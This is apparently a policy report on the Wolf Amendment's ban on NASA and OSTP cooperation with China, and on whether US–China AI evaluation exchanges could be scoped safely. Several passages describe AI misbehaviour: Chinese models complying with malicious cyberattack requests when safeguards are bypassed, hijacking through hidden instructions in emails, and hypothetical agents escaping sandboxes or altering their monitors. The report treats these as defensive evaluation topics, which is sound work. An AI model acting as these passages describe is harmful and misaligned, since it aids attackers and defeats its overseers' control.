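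In one case, NASA did investigate. Arizona State University had repeatedly certified that a NASA-funded project with Stanford University involved no collaboration with China. The project's reported results then included a 2024 paper with Chinese co-authors. One of the project's leaders, a Stanford professor, had not disclosed a position at an institute of China's main nuclear weapons developer. According to the committee, NASA concluded that the certifications appeared to be false. This is much stronger evidence than the database search because it rests on a comparison of the paper with the university's certifications.

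Anyone can read a published paper, so the committee argues that the harm comes from what the authors discuss before publication, such as failed experiments and adjustments to the equipment. This knowledge never appears in the paper and can save another laboratory months of work. This is a convincing account of how leakage could happen, but the committee does not trace such knowledge from any of its NASA papers to a Chinese weapon or spacecraft. It describes China's benefits from joint research as "diffuse, cumulative, and often difficult to quantify".

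The University of Delaware case comes closest to showing leakage. In December 2024, the university settled allegations that it had failed to tell NASA about a professor's links to the Chinese government, including a job at a Chinese university. The professor worked on satellite radar images. The committee found Chinese documents that name him as a main contributor to research on China's first small radar satellite. That work seems to have overlapped in time with his American grants. His expertise clearly served both countries, but the committee only "raises questions" about whether NASA-funded results went into the Chinese satellite.

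The report's most vivid example of leakage comes from a Duke University laboratory with funding from the Air Force, not NASA. In 2006, the laboratory built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that could deflect microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged the laboratory to collaborate with one in China, and the faculty agreed. He allegedly passed Duke's research to China, and by 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of similar materials for stealth. A Wolf-type ban on the Air Force would have made the joint work unlawful, but the student could still have worked in the Duke laboratory because the ban depends on affiliation, not citizenship.

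### How NASA and the universities replied

NASA accepted much of the criticism. In the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said the agency had cooperated and acknowledged where it needed to improve. Payload's *NASA-Funded Research May Create Chinese Security Risk, Report Says* reported that NASA has set up a research security office and is changing its grant requirements. But NASA told Rock-Torcivia, in *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (2026), that it had not adopted a new interpretation of the amendment and had applied the restriction consistently since 2011.

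Grant holders still noticed a change. Kristin West of COGR, an association of research universities, said NASA had told some of them that they could face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times what it lost to a false claim. *NASA Clamp Down On China Co-Authorship?* (Cowing, 2026) quoted a report in the journal Science that researchers considered the new limits on publishing with foreigners unprecedented. NASA's statement and the researchers' complaints are compatible, because an agency that starts threatening lawsuits over a rule it rarely enforced for 14 years increases the risk to professors without changing the rule.

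Universities and their associations had already told the committee that co-authorship is not the same as collaboration, and that authors sometimes appear on papers without their knowledge. The committee replied that a university can't treat a paper as evidence of its professors' achievements and then deny that they worked on it. That is a fair answer to the second argument, and listing people as authors without their knowledge would be a serious breach of research ethics. But it doesn't settle whether co-authorship amounts to collaboration, because a person who contributed one statistical test is an author but may never have learned anything sensitive.

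### Poor enforcement or a failed ban?

The committee argues that its findings justify tighter enforcement. NASA told it that there had been fewer than 50 certifications under the amendment, compared with hundreds of joint papers. The committee and the Washington Examiner both infer that many activities went ahead without the required certification. They want Congress to fund closer monitoring and NASA to suspend universities that repeatedly break the rules. On this reading, the United States has never properly enforced the ban. NASA had no mature research security program for most of the period and did not systematically check what its grant holders published.

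The numbers of papers and certifications aren't directly comparable, because one certification can cover many people, as the one for the Chang'e-5 samples did, and one project can produce ten papers. Still, a gap this large suggests that many researchers never asked for certification.

A critic could use the same findings to argue that the ban failed. Hundreds of joint papers appeared while it was in force, some with institutions that it should have excluded first. Meanwhile, NASA officials had to certify every bilateral meeting, even one about lunar dust. The ban was strictest on the contacts that the government could supervise most easily and did little about those the government couldn't see. A similar ban for AI could likewise stop CAISI's engineers from talking to their Chinese counterparts while American professors continued to write papers with Tsinghua researchers.

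The enforcement explanation fits the facts better, because nobody can judge a rule's effect from years in which hardly anyone checked compliance. But it weakens one of the main arguments for a ban, which is that a ban is simple to enforce. The rule is less than a page long, yet NASA needed a new office, new software and help from the police to apply it.

Comparing NASA with other agencies would be more informative than either reading. The House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) counted more than 1,400 papers from Defense Department projects with Chinese partners, about 800 of them with Chinese defence institutions. Another report, which the committee released with the House Intelligence Committee, identified roughly 4,350 federally supported papers with Chinese research ties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates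 NASA over funding 'bilateral collaboration' with CCP*. NASA's smaller number does not show that the Wolf Amendment works, because the Defense Department, which has no such ban, also funds far more research. A fair comparison would need the share of each agency's papers that had Chinese co-authors, counted in the same way over the same years, and even that would measure joint papers rather than leaks.

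### What China's space program shows about the ban

Since 2011, China has built its own space station, landed on the far side of the Moon and brought lunar soil back to Earth. Wolf could have considered the ban a success despite this progress, which an opponent could cite as evidence that it was useless. He wanted the United States neither to help the Chinese military nor to reward a government that abused human rights, and China could advance in space without either happening.

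If the aim was to slow China down, China's success doesn't show that the ban failed, because we don't know how far China would have got with NASA's help. Joint missions might have given Chinese engineers a working station five years earlier, or they might have made no difference because the program already had the money and people it needed. China launched its first small station module in September 2011, only five months after the ban became law, so its engineers must have designed it well before then.

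The claim that the ban slowed China has the same problem. The House Select Committee on China says the amendment protects American leadership in technology, but it doesn't identify anything China failed to build, or built late, because of the ban. Export controls covered much of the same technology, so they could explain any time Chinese engineers lost. Some people make a third claim, that exclusion made China stronger by pushing it to become self-reliant. The same missions are consistent with all three claims, so they aren't evidence for one over another.

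Narrower questions would be easier to answer. For example, NASA suspended its work with China on space geodesy in 2011. A researcher could compare China's later progress in that field with its progress in a similar field where its European partners stayed. The comparison would be imperfect, because China might have put extra money into geodesy to make up for the loss, but it would at least have a control group.

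### Patents and clean energy

The best-known figure against the STA comes from 2017, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement. China had commercialized these inventions without any commercial benefit to the United States.

This shows that the benefits were badly divided, but it doesn't show theft. Joint projects are supposed to produce inventions, and a Chinese partner may well have had the right to use them in China. The count doesn't show how many American patents came from the same projects, or why the United States gained nothing. If Chinese scientists filed patents without telling their American partners, they probably broke the terms. American agencies were partly at fault if they had rights to the inventions and never licensed them. The agreement was 38 years old by 2017,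 so the patents could have come at a rate of about ten a year or in a burst from a few recent projects.

The US Department of Energy and China's science ministry set up the US–China Clean Energy Research Center in 2009 for ten years, and it brought in more than 1,000 people from universities, national laboratories and companies. Officials from both countries praised its results, and a former Chinese science minister called it a model for the STA. But a number of American companies said the center concentrated on bringing new technologies to market, ignored their concerns about sharing basic American inventions, and helped China get ahead in fields such as electric vehicles.

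Neither group is neutral, since the officials were praising their own program and the companies were complaining about a competitor. China now has a strong electric car industry, but it also spent heavily on research and supported the industry in other ways. The complaint is more convincing about the center's design than about its effects. If two countries jointly develop products that their companies will later compete to sell, one side's success can easily be the other's loss. The 2024 renewal is limited to basic research, which should exclude most work of this kind.

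Critics also point to student exchanges, for which the STA provided the framework. About 124,350 graduate students from China were in the United States in 2023, while only 469 Americans were reported to be studying in China. China clearly learned more in the sense that more of its students took part, but American laboratories also benefited from those students' work, which the comparison leaves out.

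### What health cooperation produced

Supporters of the STA have their best evidence in medicine. Besides influenza surveillance, Seligsohn and Kennedy of CSIS cite a decades-long joint study that helped prevent millions of birth defects. They also credit cooperation with helping to keep HIV from spreading widely in China. They don't explain how the birth defects figure was calculated, and the two countries' scientists might have done some of this work without an agreement. Still, both countries can use these medical findings without reducing the benefit to the other.

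The House Select Committee on China says supporters should show that a collaboration gave the United States something valuable that it couldn't have got at home or from an ally. Most joint papers would probably fail this test. Collaboration on influenza passes, because a strain circulating only in China can only be collected there, and an American vaccine maker can't prepare for it without a sample or at least its genetic sequence. A long-term health study of the Chinese population also has to take place in China.

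Critics use influenza as an example too, because China reportedly withheld strains of the virus. In that episode and in the loss of access at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2019, information stopped coming from China, and neither involved a leak of American technology. Both happened while the STA was in force, so the agreement did not guarantee access, but a ban would not have made China share the strains either.

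These cases suggest that cooperation is most valuable when only China has the information, and that this is also when the United States depends most on China's willingness to share it.

### What reduced collaboration did to American research

Chinese scientists overtook the British in 2015 as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American researchers. Joint US–China papers have declined since 2018, the year the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions that included many academics. Seligsohn and Kennedy add that China's joint work with the European Union continued to grow. This makes it less likely that Chinese scientists were simply losing interest in foreign partners, and something seems to have changed between the United States and China in particular.

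Seligsohn and Kennedy report that American scientists did not make up for the drop in joint papers by finding equally good partners elsewhere. They quote one research group that found "a broad adverse effect on scientific productivity across institutions and fields". The effect extended beyond fields related to national security. According to a University of Pennsylvania study that Rock-Torcivia describes, fewer Chinese scientists were coming to the United States and staying, and ethnically Chinese scientists already there had become less productive. Britta Glennon, an economist at the same university, told her that losing a collaborator "permanently hurts" a researcher's productivity.

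Neither article gives the size of the loss, so readers can't tell whether the typical scientist lost one paper in a hundred or one in five. Simply comparing scientists' output before and after 2018 can't separate the effect of the investigations from that of everything else that happened, including the pandemic. A better study would compare Americans who had worked with Chinese partners before 2018 with similar Americans whose partners were in, say, Germany, because both groups lived through the pandemic but only the first had reason to fear an investigation.

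Rock-Torcivia also cites a 2023 study in which 65 percent of researchers said they were worried about working with China. Worry can make a scientist drop a project, but this figure doesn't measure how much research was lost.

This evidence all concerns investigations and political tension, and none of it isolates the effect of the Wolf Amendment. The amendment covers only work that NASA or OSTP pays for. It had been in force for seven years before the decline began, and joint papers increased for several of those years. The decline is also weak evidence about the STA, because universities did most of the research and the United States never thought the agreement governed them. It is better evidence of what happens when scientists don't know which contacts will get them into trouble. The lawsuits NASA threatened in 2026 could have the same effect, but it is too early for studies to show it.

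If ethnically Chinese scientists leave the United States because they feel under suspicion, they take their knowledge with them. Supporters of exclusion want to stop leakage through joint papers, but their policy could cause more leakage through emigration. The studies don't show how many of those who left were working on anything sensitive.

### How much of this applies to AI evaluators

An exchange between AI evaluators would be tiny by comparison, and might involve a dozen people from each country a few times a year. Forbidding it would not visibly affect how much research the United States produces, so the studies of lost productivity are mostly irrelevant. They would apply if a rule for CAISI also frightened university researchers, as NASA's has.

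The patent count and the clean energy dispute don't apply easily to AI evaluation either. The evaluators wouldn't be developing a product together and would be unlikely to patent a test for dangerous behaviour. A company could still lose valuable information in conversation, but patent records wouldn't show it.

That makes the House committee's argument about unpublished knowledge more relevant to AI than to many of the papers it was written about. An evaluator who describes how she set up a test, what she tried first and why it didn't work gives away the kind of knowledge the committee worries about, but she also gets the same kind from the other side. The committee's method for finding violations would fail here, because its staff worked from published papers and a private meeting about unreleased models doesn't produce any.

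AI only partly meets the committee's test for useful cooperation. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's without Beijing's help. An exchange about those models would have to offer more than American testers can learn on their own. But only people inside a Chinese laboratory know how an unreleased model behaves, or whether one of the laboratory's agents has tried to escape during a test. Americans would depend on the laboratory to share this information, as they depend on China to share influenza strains that circulate only there. The laboratory could also withhold an embarrassing result, just as China reportedly withheld the strains.

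## Whether AI evaluation can be separated from AI development

An agreement limited to AI evaluation works only if officials can tell when a conversation about testing a model has become one about improving it. This is difficult because developers constantly test their models to improve them. Limiting an agreement to particular kinds of material, such as a reporting form or a set of secret test questions, is easier than limiting it to evaluation as a whole.

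### How a test can improve the model it measures

Testers try to find out the most a model can do, because a patient criminal may find out too. They call the prompts, tools and extra training they use for this *elicitation*. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the well-known example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which significantly improved its performance on many tasks. The standing instructions of some newer models now include the phrase. Testers need such techniques to measure a model properly, but companies can also use them to improve the models they sell.

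CAISI used a similar aid when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it ran the mathematics tests with a prompt published by Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. The prompt may only have made the answers easier to grade. But if a prompt made a similar difference to a model's score for breaking into computers, anyone who learned the prompt could use it the same day.

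Test questions can also help a developer. If a company trains its model on them, the model's score rises even if it has learned little else, and the test no longer measures its ability. To prevent this, CAISI keeps some tests private, including PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It scored 74 percent on a well-known public set of software problems, compared with 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's 78. DeepSeek's model may have been trained on the public problems, or PortBench may test a skill it lacks.

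Test questions about dangerous skills are sensitive even if nobody cheats. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who wants a dangerous capability can use a numerical test to measure progress towards it. Hacking exercises that a computer can score automatically are also good for training a model to hack.

Finally, results show where a model is weak. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. Z.ai can learn from this what to fix, and an attacker can learn which kind of request the model accepts.

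In *Topics for track IIs*, a study of unofficial US–China talks, Guest and Williams (2024) name two of these dangers. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities, and "unintended capabilities disclosure" means accidentally revealing what one's own systems can do. Sharing an elicitation method mainly risks proliferation, while sharing results on an unreleased model mainly risks unintended disclosure.

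### What testers can share at less risk

Sharing definitions reveals very little, but agreeing on them takes work. In July 2026, President Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two governments can use such words for different aims, like protecting users or protecting national technology from foreign threats.

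"Incident" also needs a definition. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and several Western institutions, defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. If an AI agent escaped from its sandbox in Shanghai and engineers caught it before it did any harm, the escape might not count as an incident under this definition, though the report separately recommends sharing near misses. American testers would probably want to hear about it. The two sides could agree to count harmless escapes as incidents without describing their sandboxes.

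Statistical methods are also fairly safe to share. CAISI compares models with a technique from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that haven't taken exactly the same tests. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. A Chinese laboratory that adopted this formula could compare models more reliably, but the formula wouldn't help it build a stronger one.

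A common format for reporting results would make them easier to compare. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 about 21 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute, gave the same model 24 percent on the same test. A small change in the setup could explain the difference, but the scores alone don't show which change. Testers could use a standard form to report the model's version, the tools it had, the number of attempts, the computing budget and whether its safeguards were on, without revealing their questions.

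### How evaluation ranks against other kinds of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety by asking whether the work could advance the most capable AI generally, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They apply these criteria to four areas: methods of verifying claims about AI systems, written protocols and best practices, shared infrastructure such as computers and software, and evaluations.

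| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

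By these ratings, evaluation is riskier than protocols or verification and slightly less risky than infrastructure. None of the ratings is above moderate, and the paper says that its ranking is no reason to avoid cooperating on evaluation. The ratings are the judgments of 22 authors, not measurements of leaks, and the paper doesn't weigh the benefits of each area. None of the authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese official might be more worried about verification if it involved foreign inspectors in data centres.

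The four categories are broad. The paper puts a common definition of an AI incident, which testers would want to discuss, under protocols, the category with the lowest risk. It also considers shared testing software fairly safe, and evaluating the systems that monitor a model less risky than evaluating the model itself. Evaluation gets its one "moderate" rating because tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons require specialist knowledge that could leak. The paper therefore suggests that rivals work on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content.

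That subject may be technically safe but is politically awkward for the United States and China. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Chinese testers are unlikely to accept this as a neutral measure of false content.

In 2026, Kimmel polled 13 experts on 12 possible topics for a US–China dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They rated each topic for its value and for governments' chance of making progress on it. The highest-rated topics overall included chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats from AI, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state groups. The sample is small and comes from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals. But Treasury Secretary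 Scott Bessent raised similar topics in September, when he said the two countries needed shared protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

The subjects that Bucknall and colleagues would avoid are therefore among those the governments most want to discuss. The scope of cooperation could include these subjects but limit the material exchanged. CAISI sets a similar limit in its own publications. It reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but kept the questions private. Testers from the two countries could agree on what counts as a refusal and compare refusal rates without exchanging the questions.

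*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends something similar for companies and outside testers. It notes that full transcripts help a tester check a company's results but may reveal hazardous information, and suggests removing sensitive passages or using non-disclosure agreements. Removing passages would also work between rival governments, but a non-disclosure agreement would be much less useful because neither could easily enforce it against the other.

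China might learn more from such exchanges than the United States would. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but hadn't yet adopted them systematically. One speaker at a meeting of China's AI standards committee said the country had historically taken its testing methods from abroad, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. This evidence supports the House Select Committee on China's argument about reciprocity. But the gap may be closing, since the 2025 paper also cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests increasingly resemble American and British ones.

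### What CAISI learns without contact

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that CAISI can test most Chinese models without asking anyone because most Chinese laboratories publish their models' parameters, or weights.

CAISI downloaded the weights for GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to make sure it had set the model up correctly, then ran its own tests. CAISI didn't use Z.ai's online service, so the company never saw the questions.

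CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of an American model released about six months earlier. Its ability to carry out cyberattacks was only about four months behind. CAISI has also tested the safeguards on Chinese models. In 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

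These tests also let CAISI check developers' claims. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own test results suggested about two. But DeepSeek itself estimated a larger gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

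CAISI can't learn what Chinese developers know about their models just by downloading them. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or documents an agent reads. American testers could measure all three, but they couldn't tell whether Z.ai had done so before releasing the model. A research academy under China's industry ministry has tested Chinese models and found serious risks, but most of the results don't name the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

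The timing of no-contact tests is also a problem. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

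The testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot could still have delayed publishing the weights at that point. Once people have downloaded copies, a company can't recall them, and anyone who runs a copy can remove its safeguards. It is unclear from the published assessment whether the testers discussed their findings with Moonshot. A Wolf-type rule requiring 30 days' notice would have prevented CAISI from arranging such a conversation in the 11 days between the model's release and the planned publication of its weights.

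China can't test American models in the same way, because the strongest are available only as services that their developers control. For some of its tests, CAISI used versions of American models that the public can't get, with some of their safeguards switched off. If the two countries exchanged access to released models, China would therefore gain much more than the United States. Only access to unreleased Chinese models would give American testers something they can't already download.

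### Nine kinds of exchange under three sets of rules

The table lists nine kinds of exchange, roughly from least to most sensitive. The column on a Wolf-type ban covers the case where Congress has extended the amendment to CAISI and only Americans and Chinese take part. The STA column is based on the renewed agreement's terms, including the State Department's statement on critical and emerging technologies. The last column describes a hypothetical agreement written specifically for AI evaluation.

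| Exchange | Benefit | What the other side could gain | Wolf-type ban with certification | 2024 STA terms | Scope written for AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared terms** | Fewer misunderstandings | Very little | Easy to certify, after 30 days' notice | Doubtful, since it isn't basic research | Allowed |
| **Incident notices** | Faster response | Knowledge that something failed | Workable only if certified in advance as a channel | Outside the scope | Allowed, with fixed contents |
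| **Reporting standards** | Comparable results | Better record-keeping | Easy to certify | Possible as work on measurement | Allowed |
| **General test methods** | More reliable tests | Some help with measuring its own progress | Hard to certify as "no risk" | Possible, but reviewers could object | Allowed from an agreed list |
| **Public benchmarks run by both sides** | A check on each side's methods | A target to train for | Certifiable if the results are public | Possible between agencies | Allowed on published models |
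| **Private test questions** | Tests that models haven't seen | Training material | Would probably fail | Would probably fail review | Left out, unless the questions stay sealed |
| **Elicitation methods** | A truer measure of ability | A more capable model | Would fail | Would fail review | Left out, unless already public |
| **Safeguard weaknesses** | A chance to fix them | A way to misuse the model | Would probably fail | Would probably fail review | Allowed for flaws in the other side's models |
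| **Access to unreleased models** | Warning before release | Early knowledge of a rival's best work | Would fail | Would fail, and companies aren't covered | Left out |

All three arrangements would block most of the dangerous exchanges, so how they treat the useful ones matters more. Officials can plan a meeting on definitions months ahead, so a ban with certification would cause paperwork but little harm. Incident notices can't wait 30 days, so officials would have to certify the whole channel beforehand, as with NASA's collision warnings.

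General test methods are harder to classify. Advice on how many attempts to give a model is mostly about measurement, but advice on which tools to give it can become advice on how to draw out more of its abilities. Under a ban with a "no risk" standard, this uncertainty is a reason to refuse contact. An agreement with a defined scope could list the methods that both sides consider safe to share and leave the doubtful ones for later.

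Bucknall and colleagues mention a Cold War precedent for sharing a safety method with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Some advice on building a sandbox might also be safe to share, such as the principle that an agent shouldn't be able to change the software that monitors it, but a detailed plan of a laboratory's own sandbox would not be, because it would show an attacker where to look for gaps.

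Running public benchmarks together would be a good way to start. Suppose American and Chinese testers each download GLM-5.2 and run the same public mathematics test. If one team gets 95 percent and the other 85, their methods differ, and they can look for the difference without sharing a secret model or question. They might find that only one team had used Z.ai's prompt. The exercise would reveal little about dangerous abilities, but it would show whether the two sides can trust each other's measurements before they discuss something harder.

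The rule for disclosing safeguard weaknesses should depend on whose model has them. CAISI has already reported publicly that GLM-5.2 will help build cyberattacks, so telling Z.ai adds little risk and might lead to a safer successor. Telling Chinese officials how to get around the safeguards on an American model is much riskier, because its developer relies on them to keep dangerous abilities away from the public. A scoped agreement could allow each side to report flaws in the other's models without having to disclose flaws in its own. But these reports shouldn't include the full method of attack when a shorter description would let the developer find the problem.

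Private test questions might one day become safer to use in joint evaluations. Early experiments suggest that a tester can run questions on a model inside a sealed computing environment without showing them to the model's owner or seeing the model's weights. NIST reports that CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that has worked on such environments. But rival governments would both have to trust the environment, and each would suspect the other of having built in a back door.

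Access to unreleased models should stay off the list, even though American testers would learn the most from it. American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically copying American models by training their own models on the American models' answers, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Beijing calls the accusations groundless. If they are true, a long test session with an unreleased American model would give Chinese testers the kind of answers they need to copy it.

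### Joint tests with other countries

Even a Wolf-type ban would also allow American testers to meet Chinese ones in a larger group. The obvious one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose founding members included the United States but not China. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since refocused on the science of testing, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains.

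In the network's pilot exercise, members tested the same model and recorded their methods. According to NIST, they then discussed how differences in method had affected the results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well the tools worked together. The exercise that American and Chinese testers could try with GLM-5.2 is very similar.

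A later exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as its leaders and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. It lists neither China nor the United States. Chinese testers would have been useful because a model can behave differently in Chinese. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

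The network has since run an exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). China would be harder to include in that work, since members might not want to show it their hacking tests. The network could invite Chinese testers to the language exercises only, or ask them to comment on the best-practice guidance that UK AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

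US and Chinese companies have already worked together on testing standards. In April 2024, Ant Group, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent joined OpenAI, Meta and others on two documents presented at a United Nations conference, one of which set out a method for testing the security of large language models (TechNode's *Ant, Baidu and Tencent partner with US AI firms* (2024)). The World Internet Conference's 2026 report calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence, but its executive summary doesn't discuss what a rival could gain from them.

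A multilateral exercise has the drawback that every participant sees whatever a tester shows China, so testers will bring only material they could almost publish. That works for definitions, reporting forms and public benchmarks, but a tester who found a serious flaw in a Chinese model would probably want to tell its developer privately.

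## Legal authority, duration and workable terms for AI evaluation contacts

The Wolf Amendment does not stop a CAISI engineer who finds a flaw in a Chinese model from calling its developer. But no agreement sets out what she may say, and Congress could forbid the call next year. It is unclear how far such a ban could reach, because Congress's auditors and the Justice Department disagreed about this in 2011.

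### Who may talk to Chinese testers now

Section 526 of the January 2026 spending law, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), names only NASA and OSTP. The Secure World Foundation, a space-policy group, also lists the National Space Council as covered, but the law does not yet cover it.

The same law funds the Commerce Department but requires much less of it. The department must report travel to China and ordinarily can't send more than 50 US-based employees to one conference abroad, a limit far above what CAISI would need.

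Section 526 limits only funds "made available by this Act", and the Treasury gets its money from a different spending law. Adding the Treasury's name to the section would therefore not stop Bessent's dialogue. Congress would have to put the ban in the Treasury's own spending law or use the broader phrase "this or any other Act", which appears in several other sections of the January law.

Laws that aren't specific to China also limit what CAISI can do. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential information without legal authority, and CAISI can learn such information when it tests models under its voluntary agreements with American companies. The Case-Zablocki Act requires agencies to consult the secretary of state before concluding an international agreement. CAISI can therefore talk to Chinese testers on its own initiative, but it must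 involve the State Department before signing a binding agreement with them.

Outside experts may have their own obligations. Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China* bars researchers from sharing NASA-funded data directly with Chinese universities or their employees. A professor who advised CAISI and also held a NASA grant would have to keep that data out of any meeting with Chinese testers.

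### OSTP's two roles

The 1979 science agreement names OSTP as the American executive agent, so Washington could not formally give the job to another office without amending the agreement with China. In January 2011, OSTP's director, John Holdren, signed a protocol that extended the agreement to April 2016. Three months later, Congress barred his office from spending money to coordinate with China. The agreement remained in force, so OSTP still had a duty to China that it could not spend money to carry out.

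Since November 2011, OSTP has been able to do both by certifying its meetings to Congress. But its involvement could still complicate AI talks. If an OSTP official joined a CAISI delegation to meet Chinese testers, her part in the meeting would need a certification and 30 days' notice, while her CAISI colleagues would need neither. Leaving her out would be simpler, but she might be the one who advises the president on the subject.

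### The 2011 talks and the auditors' ruling

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that OSTP broke the original ban within a month. Armstrong (2011), a GAO lawyer, gave the details in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*.

On 6 May 2011, Holdren met China's science minister at a dialogue on innovation policy, which Holdren opened and closed. OSTP said one goal was to persuade China to drop procurement and intellectual property policies that the office considered discriminatory. On 8 May, OSTP gave a dinner for Chinese officials. Over the next two days, Holdren spoke several times at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a much larger meeting, including on climate science. OSTP put its costs at about $3,500, for the dinner and nine employees' time.

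The secretaries of state and the Treasury co-chaired the larger meeting for the United States. The ban didn't name their departments, so they could lawfully discuss cooperation with China there, although Holdren, according to GAO, could not.

Wolf asked GAO for a ruling the day after the talks ended, and GAO replied on 11 October in opinion B-321982. It held that OSTP had used its funds to work bilaterally with China, and that no later law had authorized this. GAO counted the staff's preparation, as well as the meetings, as part of this work. That was consistent with Wolf's aim as SpacePolicyOnline described it in *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*.

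GAO then applied the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available. When Congress bans spending on an activity, the amount available for it is zero, so spending even $3,500 violated the act. GAO told OSTP to report the violation, as the act requires.

OSTP had argued that the ban was unconstitutional when applied to these talks. GAO declined to consider this argument, saying that only the courts could decide whether a law was constitutional and that it knew of no court that had reviewed this one. GAO would apply the law as Congress wrote it until a court ruled otherwise.

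### The Justice Department's answer

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, had already told OSTP that it could take part. OLC set out its reasons on 19 September, in the Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011). Its argument has four steps:

1. The Constitution gives the president sole authority over diplomacy, including when to talk, what to talk about and whom to send.
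2. Meetings with Chinese officials about science policy and possible cooperation are diplomacy.
3. Congress can't use a condition on spending to control a presidential power that it couldn't control directly.
4. The ban therefore can't stop the president from sending OSTP's director to such meetings, or stop OSTP from paying for the work they require.

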